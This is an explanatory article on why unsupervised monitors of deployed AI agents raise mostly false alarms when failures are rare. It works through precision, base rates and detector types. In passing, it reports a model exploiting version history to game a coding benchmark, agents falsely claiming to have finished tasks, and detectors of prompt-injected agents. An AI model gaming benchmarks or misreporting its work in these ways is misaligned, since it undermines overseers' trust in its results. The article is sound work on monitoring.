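# False alarm rates of unsupervised monitoring for AI systems with rare failures

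## What an unsupervised monitor is and which errors it makes

An unsupervised monitor is a program that reads the records of an AI system in use and picks out behaviour that looks unusual, without having learned from examples of failure. Operators want such monitors because a deployed system leaves more records than people can read, and few of those records show whether the system did its job. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and point out that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for shifts in its inputs and outputs instead. The field's common terminology is still nascent, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), whose report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, counts any measurement of a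 system in operation as monitoring.

A run is one complete task or conversation that an AI system handles. The system may be an agent, which is a language model that works in several steps and calls tools such as databases or code. For example, a run might be changing a customer's flight. A failure is a run in which the system did something its operator would want to know about and correct. If a service handles 100,000 runs a day and ten of them fail, its base rate, the share of all runs that are failures, is 0.01%. The operator wants to find those ten without reviewing the other 99,990.

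### From signal to review

A monitor starts from a signal, which can be any machine-readable data the system produces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for what agent software should record, lists typical signals: the model's name, the type of any error that ended an operation, the number of tokens (word pieces) read and written, the reason the model stopped, and a conversation identifier that links related records. Tool calls have their own records. The text of the conversation is recorded only if an operator turns that option on. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, says this is because the text could expose personal data, and it names token usage and the duration of each operation as the two standard metrics. Some monitors therefore have only counts, timings and error codes to work with.

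Two more signals come from the model itself. One is the probability it gave to each token it wrote, which it produces anyway. The other is its activations, the numbers computed inside the network, which can be read only with access to the model's internals. The data is messy whatever its source. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes software logs as a mixture of free text, identifiers and code-like fragments that arrives in huge volume and changes form with every update.

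The monitor then turns the signal into an anomaly score, which measures how much a run differs from the reference data. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) lists the parts a detector may need: a model of normal data, a measure of how well a new case fits it, and a rule that compares the measure with a threshold. Suppose past runs took 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A run of 90 seconds is five standard deviations from the average, so its score is 5. If the threshold is 4, the monitor raises an alarm. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, apply a similar method to thousands of activations at once. They measure each step's distance from the average of successful runs, in standard deviations, and give the run the score of its most unusual step.

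*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible responses to an alarm: stop the model, pass the case to a stronger automatic checker, or call in a person. However, participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that it was unclear what to do with the information once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

A monitor does not need a threshold. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that can rank an agent's actions by priority for a reviewer, who reads from the top and stops when time runs out. The paper does not compute precision or recall, because the tool does not label actions as misbehaviour. It instead counts how many actions a reviewer reads before the first real problem.

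### What the monitor needs beforehand

For an operator with unlabelled logs, the main practical difference between algorithms is what must already exist before a monitor can work.

Hodoscope needs no labels and no advance definition of normal behaviour or misbehaviour, but it does need at least two groups of runs to compare, such as runs of two models on the same tasks. The software summarises each tool call, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group than in the others for a human to inspect.

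A monitor can instead use a reference set of normal runs. Naagarajan and Streif build theirs from "trusted" runs, successful ones that an operator can recognise from later outcomes, and they set the threshold on the same runs. The detector uses no examples of failure, but someone or something still has to confirm that the reference runs went well. That confirmation is a kind of label, though usually an easy one to get. They also report that the reference stops working when the agent changes, so each deployment needs its own.

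Other detectors learn from labelled failures. The detector in *TrajAD* (2026) is one of these, although the paper's full title includes "anomaly detection". The researchers deliberately damaged correct agent runs and trained a model on both the damaged and undamaged runs. According to *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, there are arguably no specialised algorithms for learning from labelled failures, so people use ordinary classifiers. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, usually learn from labelled failures too.

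The last kind of monitor, the expert-built indicator, uses an expert's description of what failure looks like. It may be a fixed rule, such as an alarm whenever an agent edits the tests meant to check its work, or the instructions to an LLM judge, a language model that reads a run and reports whether it shows a problem. These descriptions miss failures that the expert did not foresee. Zhong and colleagues showed a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that was looking up the solution to its task in a project's version history. The judge rated this as routine investigation and changed its verdict only when the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

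Papers use "unsupervised" both for detectors with no labels at all and for detectors with a reference set of normal data. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar data, applies it to training on normal samples alone, even when the set also contains some unlabelled anomalies. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines it as training on unlabelled data, then extends it to training data that are all normal. Other papers, such as *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours*, call training on normal data "semi-supervised", a usage that *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes as confusing. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many supposedly unsupervised methods are trained only on normal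 data, and that detection without any labels remains comparatively little explored.

When failures are rare, the useful definition of an unsupervised detector is the broad one, which covers any detector built without examples labelled as failures, with or without a reference set. It is still worth checking whether a particular result used a reference set.

### Anomalies are not failures

An anomaly score measures how much a run differs from typical runs, but whether the run is a failure depends on what the operator wanted. An unsupervised monitor can therefore flag an unusual run that did what the operator wanted, or miss a failure that looks typical.

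Anomaly detection is designed to catch behaviour that is both unusual and harmful, and sometimes the two do coincide. In the Commit0 benchmark, for example, agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. The organisers had left the project's version history in place, and Zhong and colleagues noticed a cluster of history-reading actions that was unique to one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The model was copying the original code, and its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% once the maintainers closed this loophole.

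The same method will also highlight a model that merely prefers a different way of debugging. The Hodoscope paper warns that many distinctive patterns are similarly harmless.

Runs that are ordinary but harmful are hard to detect. Naagarajan and Streif study what they call silent failures, in which a customer-service agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and closes with a fluent reply. A successful run can end in the same polite hand-off to a human, so the failure is visible only in the database, where the booking hasn't changed. Nearly all runs in a healthy service fall into the remaining category, ordinary and harmless. For example, the agent finds a booking, changes the date and confirms it, as it did thousands of times the day before.

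A perfect anomaly detector would therefore still raise an alarm over the unusual debugger and miss the polite hand-off. Which runs look anomalous depends partly on the signal, since a run with ordinary text may have unusual activations, and partly on the runs used for comparison. In the main test set of Naagarajan and Streif, 596 of 660 runs failed, so a detector that looked for rare runs might well have picked out the 64 successes. The failures could stand out because the reference set contained only successes. Hodoscope has a related weakness, since it has little to highlight when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

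### Counting the errors

Suppose the monitor in the imagined service flags 1,008 runs in a day, and someone with perfect knowledge sorts all 100,000 runs. The result might look like this.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,990 | 98,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The false alarm rate is the share of runs without failure that the monitor flags: 1,000 / 99,990, or about 1%.
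- Sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags: 8 / 10, or 80%. Some papers call this recall, and Schirmer and colleagues call it power.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures: 8 / 1,008, or about 0.8%.
- The alarm burden is the amount of work per unit of time: 1,008 alarms a day, or 84 hours of reading if each alarm takes five minutes.

Each threshold gives a monitor one false alarm rate and one sensitivity, which together are called its operating point. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. Precision depends on these two rates and on the base rate of failures, so when failures are rare enough, more than 99% of alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is 1%.

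In practice, an operator doesn't have the full table. When the monitor runs, the operator knows only the totals in the right-hand column, and can fill in the top row by carefully reviewing the alarms. Because failures are so rare, the flagged share of all runs (1.008%) is almost the same as the false alarm rate, so an operator can estimate that rate quite well without any labels. But the operator can't calculate sensitivity, because the two missed failures are among the 98,992 unflagged runs that nobody has reviewed.

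"False alarm rate" is sometimes used to mean the fraction of alarms that are false. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on storm warnings, used the phrase this way and gave 0.76 as the US figure for tornado warnings in 2003. About three in four warnings were false, which is very different from forecasters issuing a warning on three in four tornado-free occasions. *Corrigendum* (2009), by the same researchers, corrected the term to "false alarm ratio". They had also checked 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used the terms, and found that ten used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. JMA, Japan's weather service, defines the false alarm ratio as false alarms divided by all forecast events, which is one minus precision.

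This confusion also occurs in work on AI monitoring. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four test settings and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of them concerned safe runs. The paper calls this a high "false-positive rate", a term that elsewhere means the false alarm rate as defined above. In the imagined service, a monitor that flagged half of all harmless runs would be useless, because it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. A monitor with half of its alarms false might produce only eight false alarms a day alongside eight real ones, which would be excellent for rare failures. To tell which rate is meant, readers have to check whether the denominator is the number of runs without failure or the number of alarms.

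### Step, run or time window

False alarm rates are also comparable only if their denominators count the same unit, such as steps or runs. Some monitors, including those of Schirmer and colleagues and of Naagarajan and Streif, score every step of an agent's run and flag the whole run if a single score is bad. If a run has twenty independent steps and the false alarm rate is 1% per step, the rate per run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which means about 18,000 false alarms a day in the imagined service. But steps in the same run are rarely independent. If one odd request makes every step of a run look strange, the flagged steps are concentrated in fewer runs, and in the extreme case the rate per run stays at 1%. Converting a rate per step into a rate per run therefore requires knowing how the alarms cluster.

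A monitor that judges steps rather than finished runs can halt an agent before its next step, as the detector in *TrajAD* does. Zhong and colleagues also count single actions, and score a hit only when the action is itself the misbehaviour. But sensitivity per step is only meaningful if each failure happened at a particular step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that verifiably put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, and the "failing step" was a labelling convention.

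Grouping runs into time windows makes failures look more common. Some of the log studies that Ma and colleagues review use windows of log lines. In the imagined service, a day has 144 ten-minute windows of about 700 runs each. Ten failures in a day can fall in up to ten windows, so as many as 7% of windows contain a failure, compared with 0.01% of runs. Precision per window can therefore look respectable, but a reviewer who opens a flagged window still has to search about 700 runs.

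## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Three numbers determine a monitor's precision: its sensitivity s, its false alarm rate f and the base rate p. Out of N runs, pN are failures, and the monitor flags spN of them. The other (1 − p)N runs are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the flagged failures by all flagged runs cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

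This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a failure into the probability of a failure given an alarm. Suppose the imagined service has a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless runs. Its precision is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

An alarm from this monitor still makes failure much more likely. Before the alarm, the odds that a run had failed were 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 90, and raises them to about 1 to 111, so the run probably did not fail.

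Rearranging the formula gives the false alarm rate required for a precision of q, f = sp(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)). For a precision of one half, this simplifies to f = sp / (1 − p), which is about 0.009% here. To reach that precision, the monitor can raise only nine false alarms a day, the same as its number of true alarms. The table shows how precision changes with f when sensitivity stays at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
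|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

Raising sensitivity improves precision much less than lowering the false alarm rate, which can fall by several orders of magnitude. Even if the monitor reached the maximum sensitivity of 100% and caught all ten failures, its precision at a false alarm rate of 1% would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

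People often judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 fans at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest. Of these matches, 2,297 (93%) were wrong, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

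### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detectors, which search a computer system's records for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He described a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the records are grouped in tens, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The number of events matches the number of runs in the imagined service.

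He also had to guess how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred from them that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Under these assumptions, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site has about 100 false alarms a day and precision is around 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions, limits how useful a detector can be.

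He then compared this requirement with published test results. The detectors he classed as anomaly-based had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems came close to the target, including a signature detector, which looks for patterns specified in advance, and a statistical model that had learned normal sequences of system calls. The evidence was thin, because Axelsson knew of only one theoretically well-founded study of anomaly detectors, and the largest test of signature detectors used simulated traffic. He also acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption.

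The base rate is unlikely to rise enough to make most alarms true. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. He added that if intrusions ever reached 30% of activity, the site would have a serious problem. An AI service that failed that often would too, and its operator is trying to make failures rarer.

### How far current monitors are from the target

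Published monitors for AI agents have false alarm rates far above 0.009%. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested language models as auditors that watch a run in progress and raise an alarm when it seems to be going wrong. The paper's own specially trained auditor flagged 2.37% of safe runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest proprietary model in the comparison, flagged 43.20%, and GPT-4.1 flagged 85.80%. The paper treats a false alarm rate of up to 20% as deployable, but a 20% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day in the imagined service. The paper's own auditor would produce about 2,370, so its precision could not exceed 0.4%.

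In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied the precision formula to detectors of agents that obey an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or web page they read. The researchers audited eleven earlier evaluations, none of which varied the share of runs that were attacks or anomalies. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless runs, that share was between 16% and 86%.

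One of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues built is a simple statistical classifier that looks at which tools an agent used and how. It flagged 77.1% of hijacked runs and 19.2% of the others. If 2% of runs are hijacked, it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 7.6%. Abbasi and colleagues calculate a precision of 0.40% if 0.1% of runs are hijacked. At the imagined service's rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives 0.04%.

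The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless runs being monitored. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. With 2% of runs hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A service whose users often make odd but legitimate requests is therefore likely to have a higher false alarm rate than one measured on routine tasks.

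### Repeated checks

Even a very low false alarm rate per step can add up to too high a rate per run. If a run has 50 steps and each independent check has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless step, the monitor flags 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of good runs. With about 100,000 good runs a day, that is nearly 4,900 false alarms a day. To keep the rate per run at 0.009%, each check could flag only about two in a million harmless steps. The same calculation applies to 50 independent detectors that each check a run once.

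Longer runs are more likely to cause false alarms. At the same rate per check, the monitor would flag 18% of harmless 200-step runs, so its alarms would partly reflect run length.

If the checks are correlated, their false alarms cluster in fewer runs, and the share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 0.1%. That share can't exceed 5%, which it would reach only if no run had more than one false alarm.

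As an intermediate case, suppose 1% of harmless runs involve a language that the monitor handles badly. Each check of such a run has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and checks of other harmless runs never raise one. The average rate per check is still 0.1%, but the monitor now flags nearly every harmless run in the difficult language, or about 1% of all harmless runs. Correlation may also reduce the benefit of repeated checks, because checks that make the same mistakes on harmless runs may miss the same failures.

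An operator can measure the false alarm rate per run directly, without knowing how the checks are correlated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate as the chance that a successful run's score ever crosses the threshold. The method sets the threshold using the most extreme score from each successful run in a calibration set. Because each run contributes only one score, the method allows for any correlation between the steps of a run.

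In a test of a simpler method, a verifier model estimated the chance of success after each step and raised an alarm if the estimate ever dropped below a cut-off. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a cut-off of 0.4 was supposed to keep the false alarm rate to 40%, but the actual rate was 60%. Repeated checking explains only part of the gap, because even for a single check, a cut-off of 0.4 on the estimated chance of success doesn't imply a false alarm rate of 40%.

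AlignmentCheck is a publicly released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It flags a whole run if it flags any action in it. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31.3% on another, where more than a quarter of the harmless runs were hard negatives. At either rate, false alarms would far outnumber the imagined service's ten daily failures.

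### Metrics that hide the base rate

Many evaluations report metrics that barely change when the number of false alarms changes. The table compares two monitors that both catch 90% of failures, but the second raises one tenth as many false alarms as the first.

| | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision in the imagined service | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy in the imagined service | 99.0% | 99.9% |
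| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.942 | 0.947 |
| g-mean² | 0.891 | 0.899 |

When failures are rare, accuracy (the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly) depends almost entirely on the harmless runs. In the imagined service, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, which is better than either monitor. The chance that an unflagged run is harmless is similarly unhelpful. It is about 99.999% for both monitors, but a run picked at random is already harmless 99.99% of the time.

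AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 of the day's harmless runs above every failure, but scores every failure above all the other harmless runs. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet a reviewer who starts with the highest scores must read 1,000 harmless runs before reaching the first failure. The classifier that raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one had an AUROC of 0.879.

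F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it depends on the base rate, but only the base rate in the test set. On a balanced set, which has as many failures as harmless runs, the monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.942. In the imagined service, its F1 would be 0.018.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, or s(1 − f). It measures how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour, for example from the text in which the model reasons before it answers. The researchers chose a metric that ignores the base rate so that they could fairly compare models that misbehave at different rates. It suits that purpose, but because the true negative rate is usually close to 1 in their tests, g-mean² mostly follows sensitivity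 and gives little information about false alarms.

A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a g-mean² of 0.891, and so does one with a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 10%. In the imagined service, the first has a precision of 0.9% and the second 0.1%. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for the metric and said that OpenAI would report results from these evaluations in the system cards of future reasoning models. Readers of those cards would need the two rates separately to work out how many false alarms to expect.

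### Metrics that show the alarm burden

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold, so it shows how many false alarms come with each additional failure caught. However, the curve is informative only if it uses a realistic base rate, because a monitor that would be useless in practice can look excellent on a balanced test set.

Abbasi and colleagues use the sensitivity and false alarm rate at each threshold to recalculate precision for a chosen base rate. For their simple classifier, the area under the recalculated precision-recall curve falls from 0.523 at a base rate of 10% to 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while the AUROC stays at 0.879. The area still averages over thresholds that an operator would never use. Abbasi and colleagues also report AUROC because other researchers have questioned the general preference for precision-recall areas when one class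 is rare.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%, and it found no model that balanced the two well enough for reliable use. A monitor that just met both limits would have a false alarm rate of about 2.8%. The 8% base rate is far too high to represent a service with rare failures, but stating it lets readers calculate precision at lower rates. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same monitor's precision would be about 0.3%.

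Another option is to fix a low false alarm rate and report sensitivity at that rate. If a monitor catches 60% of failures at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the imagined service would have about ten false alarms and six detected failures a day. The fixed rate has to suit the volume of runs, since a rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Confirming such a low false alarm rate takes many harmless runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless runs, its true false alarm rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. One text classifier tested by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, so its rate on similar runs is probably below 0.4%, which would still allow 400 false alarms a day. Showing that a monitor's rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

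Researchers can also compare monitors by how many failures each finds for the same amount of human review, which reflects the alarm burden directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best LLM judge did. This result may not hold for rare failures, because false claims of success were common in the test data.

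### Converting a published result to a rare base rate

Readers can calculate a monitor's false alarm rate from its precision, its sensitivity and the share of failures in the test set. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for a runtime monitor. The method turns recorded runs into a small map that shows an agent's activities, such as searching and editing, and which activity follows which. The monitor follows a new run on this map and raises an alarm when the agent loops too much. On runs of SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported software problems, the monitor had a precision of 86.4% and a sensitivity of 85.2% at one threshold.

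These figures look strong despite a high false alarm rate because 84.3% of the runs failed. Out of 1,000 such runs, 843 would be failures and 157 successes. The monitor flags 85.2% of the failures, or about 718. If those are 86.4% of its alarms, it raises about 831 alarms, and 113 of them are false. It therefore flags 113 of the 157 successes, a false alarm rate of about 72%.

With that rate, the formula gives the precision at other base rates:

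| Base rate | Precision of the monitor | Precision of flagging at random |
|---|---|---|
| 84.3% (test set) | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.012% | 0.010% |

In the imagined service, this monitor would flag eight or nine of the ten failures, along with about 72,000 harmless runs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge how much the high failure rate affects their results. Their main monitor, which uses two rules, has an F1 of 0.904, lower than the 0.914 that flagging every run would score.

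The conversion assumes that sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same when failures become rare. That may be too pessimistic, because an agent that almost always succeeds probably has easier tasks and may loop less in its successful runs. Cho and colleagues also designed the monitor to stop failing runs early, which is reasonable when most runs fail. The 0.012% figure shows how little an 86.4% precision on this test set implies about rare failures, but it is not a forecast for any real service.

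The same paper reports 100% precision at a stricter threshold, where the monitor catches 11.3% of failures. The test set held one fifth of 2,000 runs, so at a failure share of 84.3% it contained only about 63 successful runs. Even with no false alarms among those 63 runs, the true false alarm rate could be almost 5%. At that rate, the imagined service would have nearly 5,000 false alarms and detect about one failure a day.

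## Anomaly detection on logs and agent traces

Most anomaly detectors compare lists of numbers, so a monitor first has to turn each run into a list. A detector can only pick up differences that this conversion preserves.

### From a raw log to numbers

Anomaly detection on logs usually starts with a log parser, a program that masks the parts of each message that vary and keeps the fixed text as an event template. *LLM meets ML*, by Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, gives the example of a message from a distributed file system, "Waiting to Receive Block 4 from 12.2.1.6", which becomes "Waiting to Receive Block … from …". The messages from one job, in order, then become a sequence of templates. Agent traces need less of this work because tool calls already have names. A run that changes a flight might become the sequence "find booking, check seats, change date, confirm".

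The simplest features are counts and totals. The run above contains one call to each of four tools, and a monitor can also record its duration and token count. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes each run with 16 features, including token totals, waiting times, the number of steps and the number of different tools. Counts ignore order, so an agent that sends the confirmation before changing the date gets the same counts as one that works correctly.

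An embedding keeps more of a text's meaning. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A monitor can embed every step of a run and average the lists to get one list for the whole run.

Log templates and averaged embeddings both discard information. Once the parser masks the amount, a $50 refund and a $50,000 refund share a template. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which looks for anomalies in single log lines, lists this among its main difficulties, because one template can cover both normal and anomalous messages. Averaging embeddings hides single steps, since one strange step in a run of 20 moves the average by only a twentieth of its distance from a usual step. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) attributes the poor results of several standard detectors on agent runs to this dilution.

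### Isolation and distance

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a run from the others. It picks a feature at random, splits the runs at a random value, and repeats until each run is alone. It does this many times and averages the number of cuts each run needed, h. The score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the average number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 runs. A run that needs ten cuts scores about 0.5, and a run that needs four scores about 0.76.

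Other detectors use distance directly. *K4* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares its own log monitor with Ladle, which scores a group of log lines by the average distance from the group's embedding to the k nearest embeddings in a normal reference set. K-means clustering groups runs around shared centres, and a monitor can then flag the runs in small or sparse groups.

Suppose a teacher asks the airline's agent to move a school party of 40 to a later flight. The agent makes 40 date changes, while almost every other run has one. The first random cut on the number of date changes will probably separate this run from the rest, and its nearest neighbour is 39 date changes away. The run gets a very high anomaly score, although the agent did exactly what the teacher asked.

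The result also depends on how the operator scales the features. If a detector uses raw token counts, a long but ordinary conversation can differ from its neighbours by thousands of tokens, while an unexpected refund adds a difference of only one.

### Reconstruction and one-class models

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a run's features into fewer numbers, then approximately rebuilds the originals from them. After training on normal runs, it rebuilds common patterns well. A run's anomaly score is its reconstruction error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt features. If most passengers add one or two bags, the network might rebuild a count of 2 as 1.8, which adds 0.04 to the score. If a band travels with nine instrument cases, the network might rebuild the count as 3, which adds 36.

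Long runs can have the same effect. Advani's own detector compresses every run, whatever its length, into 128 numbers, so it loses detail from long valid runs and reconstructs them poorly. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, where Advani also reports a drop in precision.

A one-class model draws a boundary around normal data. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a small sphere around most of the normal runs and scores each run by its distance from the centre minus the radius. Deep versions first pass the data through a neural network. Suppose the radius is 3 and an airline agent's first runs with Finnish-speaking customers have embeddings 4.1 from the centre. Those runs score 1.1 and fall outside the boundary, even when the agent answers correctly.

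### Predicting the next event

Some detectors learn which events usually follow others. DeepLog, an early neural log monitor, trains on normal sequences and estimates the probability of every possible next event. It raises an alarm if the event that occurs is not among the k most probable. A detector can instead score each event by its surprise, −ln p, where p is the model's estimated probability for that event.

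After "find booking", such a model might give "change date" a probability of 0.9, "cancel" 0.06 and "change seat" 0.03. A date change has a surprise of about 0.1. A harmless but uncommon request for wheelchair assistance, with a probability of 0.001, has a surprise of 6.9, and the monitor flags it when k is set to 3.

Agents are harder to predict than conventional software. Pathak and colleagues point out that the same query, model and instructions can produce different sequences of steps. Many legitimate steps therefore have a low probability, and a long run has many chances to include one.

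### Drift tests

A drift test compares two populations of runs, such as today's and last month's, and flags changes between them rather than individual runs. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, prediction drift is a change in the outputs, and concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to correct outcomes. A monitor can apply a statistical significance test or check whether the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold.

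With 100,000 runs a day, significance tests detect small changes. If refund requests rise from 2.0% of runs on a reference day to 2.2% today, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.002 and the monitor reports drift, though the cause may be a public holiday. But a doubling of failures from ten to twenty changes the share of any type of run by at most 0.01 percentage points, which the same test would almost certainly miss. Testing many features adds false alarms. An operator who runs 50 independent tests a day at the 5% significance level can expect 2.5 alarms a day when nothing has changed.

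Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that feature drift and prediction drift are among the properties operators monitor most often. They warn that prediction drift, which operators can observe without labels, does not by itself establish worse performance. Only two sources monitored concept drift, which is most closely connected to failure but is hard to measure without knowing the correct outcomes.

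Evidence that monitors work is scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in production. These figures cover all kinds of monitors and don't separate out drift thresholds, but Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies (indirect signs such as drift) among the field's open tasks. An operator who adopts a published drift threshold may well have no evidence that failures are more common when drift exceeds it.

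### Why harmless runs score high

The school party, the instrument cases and the wheelchair request are all rare but legitimate tasks. In the imagined service, a task requested by one customer in a thousand occurs 100 times a day, ten times as often as a failure. A large service has many such tasks, and a detector that scores rarity won't necessarily rank them below the failures.

Changes to the software produce many false alarms. When Spark, a data-processing system, moved from version 2 to version 3, its developers modified 24% of the logging statements, and 14% of the logs from the new version contained new templates. Hadadi and colleagues, who cite these figures, call them a conservative estimate of how many logs changed because they exclude changes in the order of events. If an update to the imagined service put an unfamiliar template in 14% of runs, a detector that flags every unknown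 template would raise about 14,000 alarms a day. Changes in the users, such as where they live, can also introduce new sequences or alter how often old ones occur, and an agent that gains a new tool will produce steps that no earlier run contains.

Some false alarms come from how the monitor groups events. If it cuts a shared log into windows of fixed length, a window can mix lines from several runs. For example, if one agent resets a customer's password while another issues a refund to someone else, the lines together can resemble an account takeover. Wang and colleagues report that in the production setting that prompted FAME, engineers had to review roughly 300 interleaved lines for each false alarm on a window, which took about 2.5 hours of work.

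Longer windows can also hide real failures. Chen and colleagues found that most of the anomalies their detector still missed were in windows with very few anomalous lines, where the normal lines masked them. Yet longer windows generally gave better overall results. With one simple text representation on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, the average AUROC rose from 0.688 for windows of 40 lines to 0.903 for windows of 320. Operators whose logs carry a run identifier can group lines by it to avoid mixing runs.

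Some thresholds guarantee false alarms, however well the monitor ranks runs. A monitor that flags the highest-scoring 1% of runs raises 1,000 alarms a day in the imagined service, even when nothing has failed. On a day with ten failures, at least 990 of those alarms are false. Some detectors build in a similar share through a setting for the expected proportion of anomalies. Chen and colleagues suggest a simple option for operators without labels, which is to flag anything above a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th. Because their training data are normal, that threshold would flag about 5% of similar normal runs, or 5,000 a day.

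### When a failure looks normal

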